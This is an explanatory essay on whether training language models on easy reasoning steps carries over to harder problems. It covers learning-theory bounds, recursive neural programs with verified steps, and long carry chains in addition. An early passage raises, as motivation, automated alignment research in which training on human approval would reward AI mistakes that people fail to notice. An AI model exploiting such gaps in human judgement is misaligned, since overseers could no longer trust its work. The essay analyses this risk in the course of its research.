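# Distribution shift in single reasoning steps when problems get harder

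## Why solving easy steps is supposed to solve hard problems, and what that assumes

A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each from the text so far, including what it has already written. In chain of thought, also called a scratchpad, the model writes intermediate steps before the answer. To add 478 and 256, for instance, it can write that 8 and 6 make 14, put down the 4, carry the 1 and move to the next column, so it never has to add two three-digit numbers in one go. Adding two thirty-digit numbers would take the same few operations, repeated more times.

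In machine learning, distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Harder problems usually cause some shift because they are longer or involve larger quantities. With chain of thought, though, the important mismatch is between the individual steps in hard problems and those in easy ones. A problem can be new as a whole but contain no new steps, or it can look familiar but contain steps unlike any in the model's training data.

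The question matters in practice because people can label easy problems reliably but often cannot do the same for hard ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which AI systems gradually take over the research meant to make later AI systems safe. Much of that research has no clear marking scheme and people misjudge it in systematic ways, so training on human approval would reward the mistakes that people miss. One remedy it discusses is to train on related tasks that people can mark and rely on the skill carrying over. Nobody can measure the carry-over directly, because that would mean marking the hard task, so we need some prior reason to expect it.

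Experiments on overall difficulty do not explain why training on easy problems should help with harder ones. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), Kordi, Nayak and colleagues ranked the questions in six benchmarks by how well thousands of language models had answered them, divided each benchmark into ten bands, trained models on one band at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring bands and less as the gap widened; across a wide gap it sometimes made a model worse. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy instances raised accuracy on harder ones for every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples, but accuracy still fell as complexity rose. Overall difficulty is also an imprecise measure. In Kordi and colleagues' ranking,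 it rose with the number of reasoning steps in one set of mathematics problems (a correlation of 0.49) but was almost uncorrelated with it in another (−0.08). Predicting when training on easy problems should help with harder ones requires looking at the steps themselves.

### The reduction argument and its formal support

A step is one application of the rule that turns the current state, written or internal, into the next one. The step input is everything the model conditions on when it produces a step: the current state, plus any earlier text or hidden memory it can read. Intermediate states are partial results on the way to the answer. The reduction argument is that a model that has learned the step on easy instances can solve hard instances by repeating it.

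Theorists first showed that intermediate steps make learning easier. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proves an exponential gap between learners that see intermediate results and learners that do not. Its example is computing the parity of a subset of bits (whether the number of ones is odd or even). In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, Malach (2023) proved that even linear next-token predictors, trained on chains of thought, can approximate any function that a computer can compute efficiently. But Malach's framework allowed a different predictor at every position in the chain and needed training data in proportion to the chain's length.

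*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) removes most of that data requirement by using the same rule at every step. The rule is a function *f* that maps any string to one next token. Each round applies *f* to the string so far and appends the resulting token, and after *T* rounds the last token is the answer. The learner knows that *f* belongs to some class of functions and has to learn it from examples. The number of examples it needs depends on the VC dimension *d* of the class, a measure of flexibility defined as the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no outputs. That number can grow in proportion to *d* × *T* if the examples show only final answers, but *d* × log *T* is enough if they show the whole chain. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore doubles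 the bound for whole-chain training, while answer-only training could need a thousand times as much data.

This follows from a counting argument. A set of *m* worked chains, each *T* steps long, contains *mT* applications of the same *f*. A class of dimension *d* can behave in at most roughly (*mT*)^*d* different ways on that many inputs. The number of examples needed to single out a good candidate depends on the logarithm of that count, *d* log(*mT*), so chain length affects it only logarithmically.

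*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) removes even the logarithm, but adds another factor that depends on the class. It also shows that under answer-only training almost any growth rate between constant and linear can occur. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, 2026) then proves that learning to reproduce whole chains, where one wrong token makes the whole chain wrong, takes no more examples in the worst case than learning the single-token rule behind them. Li's learner is far too slow to be practical. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) reaches the same rate for two-symbol alphabets with an old method that takes little compute, which is to train several predictors on random resamples of the data and let them vote on each token.

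Learning a long chain of steps takes no more examples than learning one of those steps. This is the best formal support for the reduction argument, but it is easy to read too much into it.

### What the argument assumes

In these results, the training and test prompts come from the same distribution. Joshi and colleagues also fix the number of steps *T* in their definitions. Altabaa and colleagues state that their training and test chains have the same length, and they treat length generalization, meaning correct performance on instances longer than any seen in training, as a separate question. The guarantees therefore apply to a learner that has already studied worked solutions to problems as hard as those on the test. The theorems show that such a learner needs surprisingly few of these solutions, but they don't cover the case where someone can label only easy problems.

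Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, come closer to the case at hand. Their learner never sees a complete solution to the target problem, only separate steps. They prove that the error on the whole problem is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on its steps, and then they ask what happens when the training steps come from the wrong distribution. Each step picks up a penalty:

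final error ≤ *C* · *k* · Σᵢ (error of step *i* on training inputs + discrepancy of step *i*)

Here *k* is the number of tokens per step and *C* is a constant. The discrepancy is the largest gap, over every predictor the learner might have ended up with, between error on the target problem's step inputs and error on the training data's step inputs. This is a worst case, so a particular model may do much better than the bound. Still, the reduction argument depends on the discrepancy being small. Low error on the training steps ensures good solutions when there is no discrepancy, but when it is large, even perfect performance on those steps doesn't guarantee good solutions to the target problem.

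A cruder version, which ignores probabilities, is easier to use. Write S(*n*) for the set of step inputs that arise on instances of size up to *n*. Training on instances up to size *m* is enough only if S(*n*) lies within S(*m*) for every larger *n*, or if the model extrapolates correctly to step inputs outside S(*m*). Coverage is the extent to which the step inputs on hard instances also arose in training on easy ones. A set of step inputs is closed if it stops growing once instances reach a certain size.

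### Two sums

In column addition with a written carry, each step takes two digits and an incoming carry of 0 or 1, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible step inputs, however long the numbers are. Sums of one-digit numbers cover only the 100 with no incoming carry, because the units column has no column to its right. A model trained only on these sums has never had to add an incoming carry. Two-digit sums can cover all 200 if shorter numbers get a leading zero (07 + 08 supplies the case of two zeros and a carry), so longer numbers add no new step inputs.

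Another example is keeping a running total of a list of random digits: 3, then 3 + 8 = 11, then 11 + 5 = 16. The rule is no harder to state, but the total has no upper limit as lists get longer. In a five-digit list, the total before an addition is at most 36, which requires the first four digits to be nines. In a 20-digit list, the average total reaches 36 after the eighth digit, so about 11 of the 19 additions start from a total that no addition in a five-digit list could start from. Five-digit lists also rarely reach the top of their own range: only one in 10,000 reaches 36 before its last addition, and only about 1.3% get above 30. A training set of a few hundred five-digit lists will therefore include very few examples from the upper range, though S(5) formally includes it.

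The difference lies in what the state has to hold. If only the last digit of the total is needed, the set closes at 10 × 10 = 100 step inputs, and lists of two digits can show all of them. If the full total is needed but each addition is done column by column with a written carry, the unfamiliar addition 87 + 6 breaks down into familiar ones. So whether a task has a closed set depends partly on how one writes out the work.

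The figure of 200 applies to a machine that reads only two digits and a carry. A language model also reads the rest of the problem, every column already done, and the position of each symbol. Its input at the fortieth column of a long sum is therefore a text that no short sum contains. The set of possible inputs stays closed only if the model has learned to find the three symbols that matter and ignore the rest, or if somebody shows it only those symbols, as in the recursive programs whose few possible steps people can check one by one. Writing less down does not solve this. If the model leaves out the carries, it has to work out each one by looking back along the carry chain, the run of neighbouring positions through which a single carry passes, and longer numbers allow longer chains.

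### Ways for a step to be unfamiliar

A running total of 87 is unfamiliar content to a model trained on lists of five digits, because it has never handled that number as a running total. A table of cases would have fitted the training data as well as the general rule, but only a model that has learned the rule will get this step right.

Unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts are a milder problem. Suppose training has shown the digits 7 and 8 together, and has shown incoming carries, but never 7 and 8 with an incoming carry. A model that handles the digits and the carry separately has already learned what it needs for this step. Liang and colleagues tested something close to this with Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on a task with five operations on strings of symbols, such as reversing a string or removing duplicates. They left one operation out of all the multi-step training problems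 but kept it in the single-step ones. The models still got between 67% and 87% of nine-step problems right, depending on the operation. Models trained to answer without writing steps got at most 10% right.

Unfamiliar length or position can cause errors even when the rule, the state and the symbols are all familiar. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) gives a small example. A model learned to apply a letter substitution twice in a row. On a problem that required applying it only once, turning AABD into NNOQ, the model padded its reasoning to the two-step length of its training data and got the answer wrong. The unfamiliar length was enough to cause the error, even though the model knew the substitution.

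Training a model on every possible input to a step does not guarantee that it will perform that step correctly in a longer problem. The classic demonstration is *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022). One of its tasks was parity, where the model goes through a string of bits and writes down after each one whether the count of ones so far is odd or even. Each step depends only on the previous parity and the next bit, so there are four possible inputs, and one or two short strings can cover them all. The team fine-tuned language models on written-out solutions for short strings. On longer strings, the models made mistakes even in the first few steps, at positions that training had covered thoroughly, because the whole input was longer. Padding the strings so that each relevant bit was at a familiar distance helped somewhat. The team mainly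 blamed distractors, the irrelevant bits that the model had to ignore to find the right one. Results were much better when they rephrased parity as a story about coin flips and put a few worked examples in the prompt. A large model could then extend the written template from short examples to 20 flips. These models are old, so their scores should not be taken as a limit on current ones.

### Where the errors come from

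A long chain can fail without any distribution shift, because small errors accumulate. If each of 100 independent steps has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.999^100, or about 90%, and the way to improve that is to make each step more reliable. If 20 of those steps instead have unfamiliar inputs and fail 5% of the time, success drops to 0.999^80 × 0.95^20, or about 33%. The average step is still right 98.9% of the time, which would look good on a chart.

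In those 20 steps, the hard problem itself causes the shift, because it leads to unfamiliar step inputs even though every earlier step was correct. Shift can also come from earlier errors. When the model makes a mistake, the mistake becomes part of the text it reads, and the model has to continue from a state that correct solutions never reach. A model trained only on solutions without mistakes has no practice at that, and some models do get worse when they condition on their own mistakes.

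The two kinds of shift call for different remedies and have different effects. More varied easy problems, or another way of writing the state, may cure the first. The second calls for fewer mistakes, or for practice at recovering from them. Altabaa and colleagues observe in a proof that a model follows the correct chain until its first mistake, so it reproduces the whole chain if and only if it would get every step right given the correct history. Shift caused by earlier errors therefore cannot lower the share of flawless chains, because the chain already has a flaw when that shift begins. It does affect how far a failed attempt strays, whether the model can repair the damage, and any score that counts steps one at a time.

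The same observation justifies the single-step test. The test gives the model a correct history, scores only its next step, and then restores the correct history before the following step. It does this along chains from both easy and hard instances. If accuracy per step is the same on both, the model fails on hard problems only because errors accumulate. If accuracy drops on the hard ones, the instance itself has caused a shift, since the history contained no errors. The other kind of shift, caused by errors in the history, can be measured by inserting a mistake and seeing how much worse the next step gets.

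Final scores can give a hint when nobody has run the test. In the string task of Liang and colleagues, models trained on single steps solved 92% of three-step problems. If every step was equally reliable, that implies about 97% accuracy per step and 77% on nine-step problems, but the measured nine-step score was 22%. The steps of a nine-step problem were therefore harder in some way, probably because of the list of pending operations that the model copies from step to step. That list holds one entry in a single-step exercise and nine at the start of a nine-step problem. Training on three-step problems instead, with the same budget of steps, raised the nine-step score to 79%. Dropping the list would make the steps look more alike, but each next step depends on it. When the experimenters removed it from the written steps, accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68%.

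Making single steps more accurate does not always make final answers more accurate. In *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs*, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to chain arithmetic operations on the numbers from 0 to 30. They compared two designs, one of which reused the same modules in several layers. With 64 training examples, reuse cut the error on single steps by 3.5 to 7.7 percentage points in all ten runs. But when the models ran on their own outputs, the error on final answers changed by less than 0.2 points in either direction, and both designs stayed near chance. When steps fail that often, very few chains end in a correct answer, and improving each step by a few points makes no visible difference.

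The test also requires correct histories for hard problems. A short program can generate any number of them for sums, puzzles and sorting, which is why most of the evidence comes from such tasks. No such program exists for the research tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues, and a person who could write out the correct history would have little need for the argument that solving easy steps solves hard problems.

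## Recursive programs whose possible steps can all be checked

If a task has a small, closed set of step inputs, one can run the single-step test on every step input that will ever occur, rather than on a sample that may not be representative. Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, did this for neural networks that had learned addition and three kinds of sorting from examples. They gave the first proofs that a learned program of this kind works on inputs of any size. Most of the effort went into making the set small enough to check.

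### A controller that calls subprograms

Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, had introduced the design that Cai and colleagues used. A Neural Programmer-Interpreter, or NPI, is built around a controller, which is a recurrent network: it takes its inputs one at a time and carries a hidden memory from each to the next. The controller never reads the whole problem. At each step it receives a small slice of the environment *e*, the program *p* that is now running and that program's arguments *a*, and it updates its memory *h*:

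*h*ₜ = *f*(*e*ₜ, *p*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *h*ₜ₋₁)

It uses *h*ₜ to produce the next program to call, the arguments for that program, and a probability that the current program has finished. If that probability exceeds 0.5, the current program returns. A few primitive programs write a symbol or move a pointer, and the rest only call programs.

When one program calls another, a stack stores the caller's memory and restores it when the call returns. The called program starts with *h* set to zero. The training data are complete execution traces, which give the correct output for every step. Reed and de Freitas trained a single NPI that could run 21 subprograms.

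### How a recursive call removes the length of the problem

For addition, the environment is a grid with four rows: the two numbers, the carries and the answer. Each row has a pointer, and the controller reads only the four symbols under the pointers. To add 478 and 256, the program ADD first calls ADD1, which adds the current column. ADD1 reads 8 and 6, writes 4 in the answer row and calls CARRY, which writes a 1 in the carry row of the next column. ADD then calls LSHIFT, which moves all four pointers one column to the left, to the 7, the 5 and the carried 1.

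In the original version, ADD calls ADD1 and then LSHIFT, and repeats this until it runs out of digits. Its hidden memory lasts through the whole loop, so by the fortieth column the memory has been updated nearly 80 times, which never happens in a short sum. The symbols under the pointers come from a closed set, but the step input also includes the memory, which can be in a state that training never produced.

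Cai and colleagues kept the same network but changed the training traces so that ADD calls itself after LSHIFT. The new call starts with an empty memory and its pointers on the tens column, so the controller is now starting the sum 47 + 25 with a carry coming in. Its step input doesn't show that there was a units column or how many columns came before this one.

### Checking every case

The condition to verify is

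for every *i* in *V*, *M*(*i*) = *P*(*i*)

Here *V* is the set of valid sequences of step inputs within a single call, *M*(*i*) is the learned model's next output and *P*(*i*) is the correct program's. *V* contains sequences because the model's memory lasts for the whole call. A call to the recursive ADD takes a fixed number of steps, so its sequences are short and finite in number. The looping ADD has longer sequences for longer numbers, so no finite check can cover them all.

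If the condition holds, every step in solving a valid problem is correct, by induction. The first step's input is in *V*, so its output is correct, and each correct output leads to another input in *V* until the program ends. There are therefore no earlier errors to shift the inputs of later steps.

To build *V*, Cai and colleagues start with everything the controller could observe when the top-level program begins a valid problem. They then follow the correct program and work out what the controller could observe after each call. For every subprogram, they keep a table that maps observations at its start to observations at its end. Because the subprograms call one another, a change in one table can change others, so the procedure repeats until no table changes. They then search for actual problems whose correct solutions together produce every sequence in *V*. These problems form the verification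 set, and the model has to reproduce the correct trace on each one.

For addition, the verification set contains 20,181 sums, about a hundred times the 200 step inputs of column addition. It is larger because a single call to ADD spans two columns. The controller reads the next column after LSHIFT while its memory still holds the current one. Two neighbouring columns hold four digits and one incoming carry, which makes 10⁴ × 2 = 20,000 cases. The leftmost column has no neighbour and adds 181 more: 100 without an incoming carry, and 81 with one, because a number of several digits can't begin with zero.

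The proof is invalid if *V* is too small. If *V* had left out the case of a 9 and a 0 with an incoming carry, the model could have passed every test and still got 199 + 101 wrong, and the induction would have failed at that column. Building *V* from runs of the correct program on many random problems may miss rare sequences, so Cai and colleagues require a check of every pair of observations that can follow each other. If *V* is too large, it includes sequences that no valid input produces and for which the correct program may have no defined output.

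The training set for addition had only 200 traces of at most three digits each. That is at most 600 columns, or about 3% of the cases in the verification set *V*, yet the model got every case in *V* right. The network therefore handled unfamiliar combinations of familiar digits and carries correctly, and the check could confirm this without anyone knowing why it did.

### What recursion did for accuracy

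On addition, the main benefit of recursion was a proof of correctness, since the recursive and looping versions both added 5,000-digit numbers correctly. Their results differed only when Cai and colleagues cut the training data to five one-digit sums. The looping version then failed on long sums made up of those columns, which the recursive version could still do.

The other tasks show much larger gaps. Each figure below comes from 30 random problems.

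| Task and training data | Size tested | Non-recursive | Fully recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort, 100 traces, arrays of at most 2 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| | 3 | 6.7% | 100% |
| | 8 | 0% | 100% |
| | 90 | 0% | 100% |
| Quicksort, 4 traces, arrays of 5 | 7 | 100% | 100% |
| | 11 | 73.3% | 100% |
| | 20 | 30% | 100% |
| | 70 | 0% | 100% |
| Topological sort, 1 trace, graph of 5 vertices | 5 | 6.7% | 100% |
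| | 8 | 0% | 100% |
| | 70 | 0% | 100% |

The topological sort figures come from a deliberately starved model. With six training graphs, both versions handled everything up to 120 vertices.

Bubble sort also shows what happens when the recursion is incomplete. The program sweeps through the array, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, then goes back to the start and sweeps again. BUBBLESORT calls BUBBLE for the sweep and RESET for the return, and BUBBLE calls BSTEP once for each pair of neighbours. A partly recursive version, in which only BUBBLESORT called itself, scored 23% on arrays of three and 0% on arrays of eight.

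With the recursive call, the memory no longer carried the number of sweeps, but within each sweep BUBBLE still looped over the array without resetting its memory. An array of two has one pair, so in the training traces BUBBLE calls BSTEP once and stops. Those traces fit the rule "stop after one comparison" as well as "stop at the end of the array", so a single loop whose length depends on the input is enough to spoil the result. In the fully recursive version, BSTEP calls itself, and so does LSHIFT, which performs the return. Each BSTEP call starts with fresh memory, and the last one has its pointer past the end of the array and returns immediately. Even an array of two then shows the controller both when to continue and when to stop.

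### What people had to supply

Topological sort orders the vertices of a directed graph so that every arrow points forward. Cai and colleagues did not give the controller the number of the vertex it is on, because training on graphs of seven vertices would not include vertex 8 or any higher number. The running total had the same problem. The controller instead receives two colours, which record whether certain vertices have been visited, and one bit for whether the stack is empty. With four possible colours, there are at most 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 observations, and 73 graphs were enough for the verification set.

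In quicksort, the environment compares the numbers and gives the controller only the results, so the controller just has to choose the next call. Sorting a single ten-element array covers every sequence in *V*. An earlier version of the quicksort program generalized just as well, but it was so complicated that working out *V* became impractical, so Cai and colleagues rewrote it.

The bubble sort scores in the table come from an unverified model that reads digits. The proof covers a variant that receives the results of comparisons and was trained on three arrays of six or seven elements. The variant's recursive form also scored 100% at every length tested.

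People chose what the controller could observe, wrote out the traces, decided where each recursive call should go, and used the correct program *P* to build *V*. Anyone who has *P* can run it directly. The result shows that the assumption behind the reduction argument can be true of a trained network and that people can sometimes prove it. It does not show how to achieve this on a task that nobody knows how to program. Cai and colleagues also say that the check is infeasible when the inputs are images of handwritten digits or recordings of speech, where the base cases alone could be infinite.

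Later work has reduced some of this labour. *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning* (2019) replaces the execution traces with a library of programs to learn and a test for whether each one has run correctly, though people still have to choose the subprograms.

### Verifying the controller once

A proof of this kind applies to one set of weights, so it no longer holds once the controller is trained on another task. Xiao, Liao and Yuan (2018), in *Improving the Universality and Learnability of Neural Programmer-Interpreters with Combinator Abstraction*, avoided this problem by limiting the controller to running four program templates, called combinators. These templates do things in order, choose between two courses of action, repeat along a line, and repeat along the branches of a tree. Each has blanks for the names of other programs. For example, one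 sweep of bubble sort is the line template with "compare and swap" as the action and "shift right" as the way to move to the next position.

A separate small network, the detector, checks whether the pointer has reached the end of the array and passes the controller a single yes or no. The controller's input at each step is therefore a template, one bit and a short memory. Xiao and colleagues train the controller on 11 traces, then verify and freeze it. A new task needs only new detectors and a new choice of names for the blanks.

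Verifying bubble sort this way took 123 test inputs for four detectors, compared with 2,078 for the six subprograms of the recursive NPI. These inputs go to separate parts of the system, so the counts aren't comparable with the single ten-element array, which produces many step inputs on its own. After learning new programs, the frozen controller still ran all the old ones correctly, while recursive NPIs scored between 1.7% and 12.9% on theirs. Xiao and colleagues say that any recursive program can be rewritten with the four templates, and they give a conversion procedure but no formal proof. Someone still has to work out which conditions a new task needs to detect.

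### Verification without recursive traces

A network can also have a finite set of cases without recursion. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, train networks to run graph algorithms such as shortest-path search. Each vertex and edge must be in one of a fixed number of states, and each vertex receives exactly one message per round. A vertex's next state depends only on its current state and that message, so a person can list and test every transition. Edge weights have no upper limit, so they go through a separate channel, where the network can compare, move and add them without storing them in its state. After training on graphs of at most 16 vertices, the networks solved every test graph of up to 1,600 vertices on six tasks. On breadth-first search with 1,600 vertices, an ordinary graph network got 98.5% of the vertices right but did not solve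 any graph completely.

These networks still needed the correct state at every step of training. Without it, none learned breadth-first search perfectly. The best ones tended to use their states to number the graph's layers outward from the starting node, so they failed on graphs with more layers than they had states.

Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, use weaker supervision. Their traces show what the correct program reads, what it writes and where it moves, but not its internal state or where any subprogram begins. The controller's memory is never reset. After training on sums of at most three digits, their best decimal controllers added two 5,000-digit numbers made entirely of nines, which takes about 50 million correct actions in a row.

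Even that isn't a proof. Papazov and colleagues show that no general procedure can take two such programs and compute an input length such that, if the programs agree on all inputs up to that length, they agree on every input. They also construct a faulty program for binary addition that matches the correct one on every sum of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. Training on all the shorter sums therefore could not distinguish the two programs. The faulty program isn't much more complicated, with 14 internal states compared with 11 for the correct one.

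They therefore extract a small finite program from each trained network and prove that it matches the correct program at every length. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, wrote the proofs and the researchers verified them. Applying the result to the network itself requires a further assumption, for example that its memory never drifts far from the states of the extracted program, and the evidence for that comes from experiments. Cai and colleagues don't need the assumption, because their controller's memory always returns to zero within a few steps.

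### Language models with a fresh context for each subproblem

A language model can also make recursive calls. It writes a special marker to open a subproblem, solves the subproblem in a new context that contains nothing else, and passes back only the answer. Nobody can list every text that such a context might contain, so proofs like those above are not feasible, but experiments can still measure how much the new context helps.

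Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the cleanest comparison in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. They trained the same small transformer in two ways on the same worked solutions to nested arithmetic expressions. The chain-of-thought model read the whole solution so far, while the recursive model read only the current subproblem. Both were almost perfect up to the training limit of 595 tokens. On solutions 1.5 to 2 times that length, the recursive model scored 99.6% and the chain-of-thought model 14.2%. Beyond five times the limit, where some subproblems were longer than any in training, the recursive model dropped to 76.4%.

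That drop fits a guarantee they prove. If a model reads only the current subproblem and was correct on it in training, it stays correct when that subproblem appears in any larger problem. The guarantee doesn't extend to new subproblems. Recursion therefore removes the shift caused by the surrounding text, but not any shift within the subproblem.

Yang and colleagues also prove that a chain-of-thought model can represent the recursive rule with little extra overhead, so the models didn't fail for lack of capacity. To test what such models learn instead, the researchers built training sets in which an intermediate value from deep in the solution always equalled the final answer. When the two values differed at test time, the chain-of-thought model gave the intermediate value 92.7% of the time and the right answer 7% of the time. The recursive model, which had no access to the intermediate value,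 was right 87.3% of the time.

On harder search problems the gains are less complete. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters to decide whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. It trained on easy and medium puzzles and scored 98% and 95% on those. On hard puzzles, which have more conditions, it scored 64%, where guessing would score 50%. Every context includes the original puzzle, so harder puzzles lengthen the input to every step, even with recursion. They also trained small models to reproduce an exact search of positions in Go on a 4 × 4 board. On searches longer than those in training, the recursive model got 38.5% of the traces entirely right, against 1.0% for chain of thought. One mistake fails the whole trace, so these scores don't show whether failures came from unfamiliar steps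 or accumulated errors.

*Recursive Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to general text. The model treats a long prompt as external data and calls itself on pieces of it. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples of this from unrelated domains improved its performance on four long-context tasks by a median of 28.3%. The model chooses what each call will read, whereas Cai and colleagues made that choice by hand, and their proofs depend on it.

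## Long carries in addition

In the sum 4,444,447 + 5,555,553, the units add up to 10 and produce a carry. The digits in each of the other six columns add up to 9, so every column passes the carry on, and the total is 10,000,000. A model that writes each carry down performs the same step six times: 4 plus 5 plus the carried 1 gives 0, carry 1. This step, one of the 200 cases of column addition, also occurs in 47 + 53. Such a model can handle a chain of any length if it can still find the right digits in a longer text. Marking the digits can make them easier to find.

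A model that writes only the answer must work out the whole chain of carries internally. If the second number ended in 2, the total would be 9,999,999, so every digit of the answer depends on the units. In a two-digit sum, no digit of the answer depends on a column more than two places away, so a model trained on two-digit sums has never had to combine information from digits seven places apart. This shift comes from the problem itself, even though every symbol is familiar and so is each column on its own.

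Only columns whose digits add up to 9 can lengthen a chain. If the digits add up to 10 or more, the column sends a carry whatever arrives from the right, and if they add up to 8 or less, it never does. *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) found this distinction inside small two-layer transformers trained on sums with totals below 1,000. The first layer added the digits in each column and separated the results into below 10, 10 or more, and exactly 9. The second layer worked out which columns receive a carry and added the 1. In sums this small, a carry can pass through at most two columns, so training does not require a mechanism for longer chains.

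Long carries are also hard for language models because they usually write the leading digit first. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) finds that they add as if they looked only one column ahead. That is enough for the first digit of 147 + 293, because 4 + 9 produces a carry whatever the units are. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units, and on sums like this the shortcut is right only half the time. In *Rational Transductors* (2026), a two-layer transformer trained on numbers of 10 to 40 digits got no 100-digit sums right. A model with the same backbone and an added state that it updates column by column learned the exact rule.

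### The Neural GPU

The best-known experiments on long carries used the Neural GPU, a 2015 design that applies the same small local operation across its whole input, repeating it as many times as the input has symbols. This gives it enough rounds to pass a carry from one end of a number to the other. Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, trained it on 20-digit numbers and found that successful models got every digit right in over 99% of random 100-digit sums, but failed when a carry had to travel far.

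One experiment tested 1,121 decimal adders that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. Each adder's limit was the carry-chain length at which it began to get more than half of the sums wrong. For 94% of the adders, this limit was between 7 and 9 digits. Another 5.5% lasted to at least 33 digits, including about 1% that lasted to at least 52 and one that lasted to 112. Almost none had limits between 9 and 33. By a rough extrapolation, finding one adder that handles chains of 1,000 digits would take 200 million training runs.

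Adding sums with long carries to the training data helped only with carries no longer than those. The training numbers had 20 digits, so no carry could cross more than 20 positions. The resulting models usually got carry chains of 20 positions right, but not chains of 30. They had not learned a rule for carrying that works at any distance.

### Why random sums hide the fault

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add up to 10 or more and 10 add up to exactly 9. A random column therefore starts a carry with probability 0.45 and passes one on with probability 0.1. A chain of at least seven columns needs one column that starts a carry and six neighbours that pass it on. In a 20-digit sum it can start at any of 14 positions, so the probability is about

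14 × 0.45 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.0000063

or about 6 in a million. A random 100-digit sum has 94 possible starting positions, which raises the probability to about 1 in 24,000. An adder that failed on every one of these chains would still get more than 99.99% of random 100-digit sums right. Testing on longer random numbers hardly helps, because the probability grows only in proportion to the length of the numbers but falls tenfold with each column added to the chain.

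Price and colleagues' binary adders also suggest that the limit on carry length came from the training data. These adders typically failed on carries of more than 20 positions, while most decimal adders became unreliable after about 6. A random column passes a carry on with probability 1/2 in binary and 1/10 in decimal, so both kinds of adder broke down when carries became rarer than roughly one in a million. The few decimal adders that stayed reliable on carries of more than 33 positions had the same kind of training data, and a random test could not have distinguished them from the others.

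### Runs of carries and carries that travel

Experiments on transformers seem at first to contradict this. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (Jelassi, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trained models on sums of up to five digits and tested them on up to 20. In one model that got 57% of 20-digit sums right, almost all failures were on sums with at least three carries in total and at least two in a row. More carries or longer runs beyond those thresholds did not lower accuracy further.

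Several carries in a row are usually separate carries. In 777 + 555, every column makes 12 and would send a carry without receiving one. Once a column has received a carry, it sends a carry with probability 0.55, because 45 of the 100 digit pairs make 10 or more and another 10 make 9. Runs are therefore common, and about 9% of random 20-digit sums contain at least seven carries in a row. A single carry that travels through seven columns is about 15,000 times rarer, so counting consecutive carries gives almost no information about long chains.

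In *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2024) measured the two separately. Longer runs of carries barely affected their model's accuracy, while longer chains through columns that sum to 9 reduced it sharply. This difference explains most of the disagreement. It also fits Jelassi and colleagues' threshold of two, since a carry can't travel unless two neighbouring columns both carry. However, the threshold rests on few ordinary sums, because only about one in 70 random 20-digit sums has no two carries in a row.

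Some of the failures may have had little to do with carries. Jelassi and colleagues' model usually got only a few digits wrong, most often the two leading ones, which are furthest from the positions it was trained on. Accuracy depended heavily on how the transformer represented position. With absolute encoding, which gives each position its own label, their models got at most 3.1% of six-digit sums right. With relative encoding, which records the distance between symbols, the best models got 98.3% of 15-digit sums right. Models with absolute encoding failed even when the task was to add each column and discard the carries, so unfamiliar positions were enough to cause failure.

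Even with positions handled, the training data has too few long chains. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained on 100,000 sums of up to five digits. Only about 0.08% of random five-digit sums contain a chain of four columns, and by the calculation above, about five sums in the training set would contain a chain of five. Average accuracy stays high on 50-digit sums because chains of up to four columns still account for 99.8% of cases. When they chose training sums so that all chain lengths were equally common, the model saw about 16,000 chains of five and did better on 40-digit sums with long chains, including chains longer than any in training. An even mixture of this set and ordinary random sums worked best at most chain lengths.

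This remedy uses only short sums, which are easy to check. A training set of easy problems can be too uniform, and including rarer easy problems broadens its coverage without making any problem longer. The Neural GPU results are a reason for caution about how far the benefit extends.

### Carry structure without extra length

Longer numbers usually bring longer carry chains, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) separates them by changing the number base. Its models learn a map that multiplies odd numbers by 3 and adds 1. In base 6, three times a digit leaves a remainder of 0 or 3 when divided by 6. The incoming carry is at most 2, which is too small to reach the next multiple of 6, so each column's outgoing carry depends only on its own digit and carries don't propagate. They can propagate in base 8, where a digit of 5 gives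 15 and an incoming carry of 1 makes it 16, raising the outgoing carry from 1 to 2.

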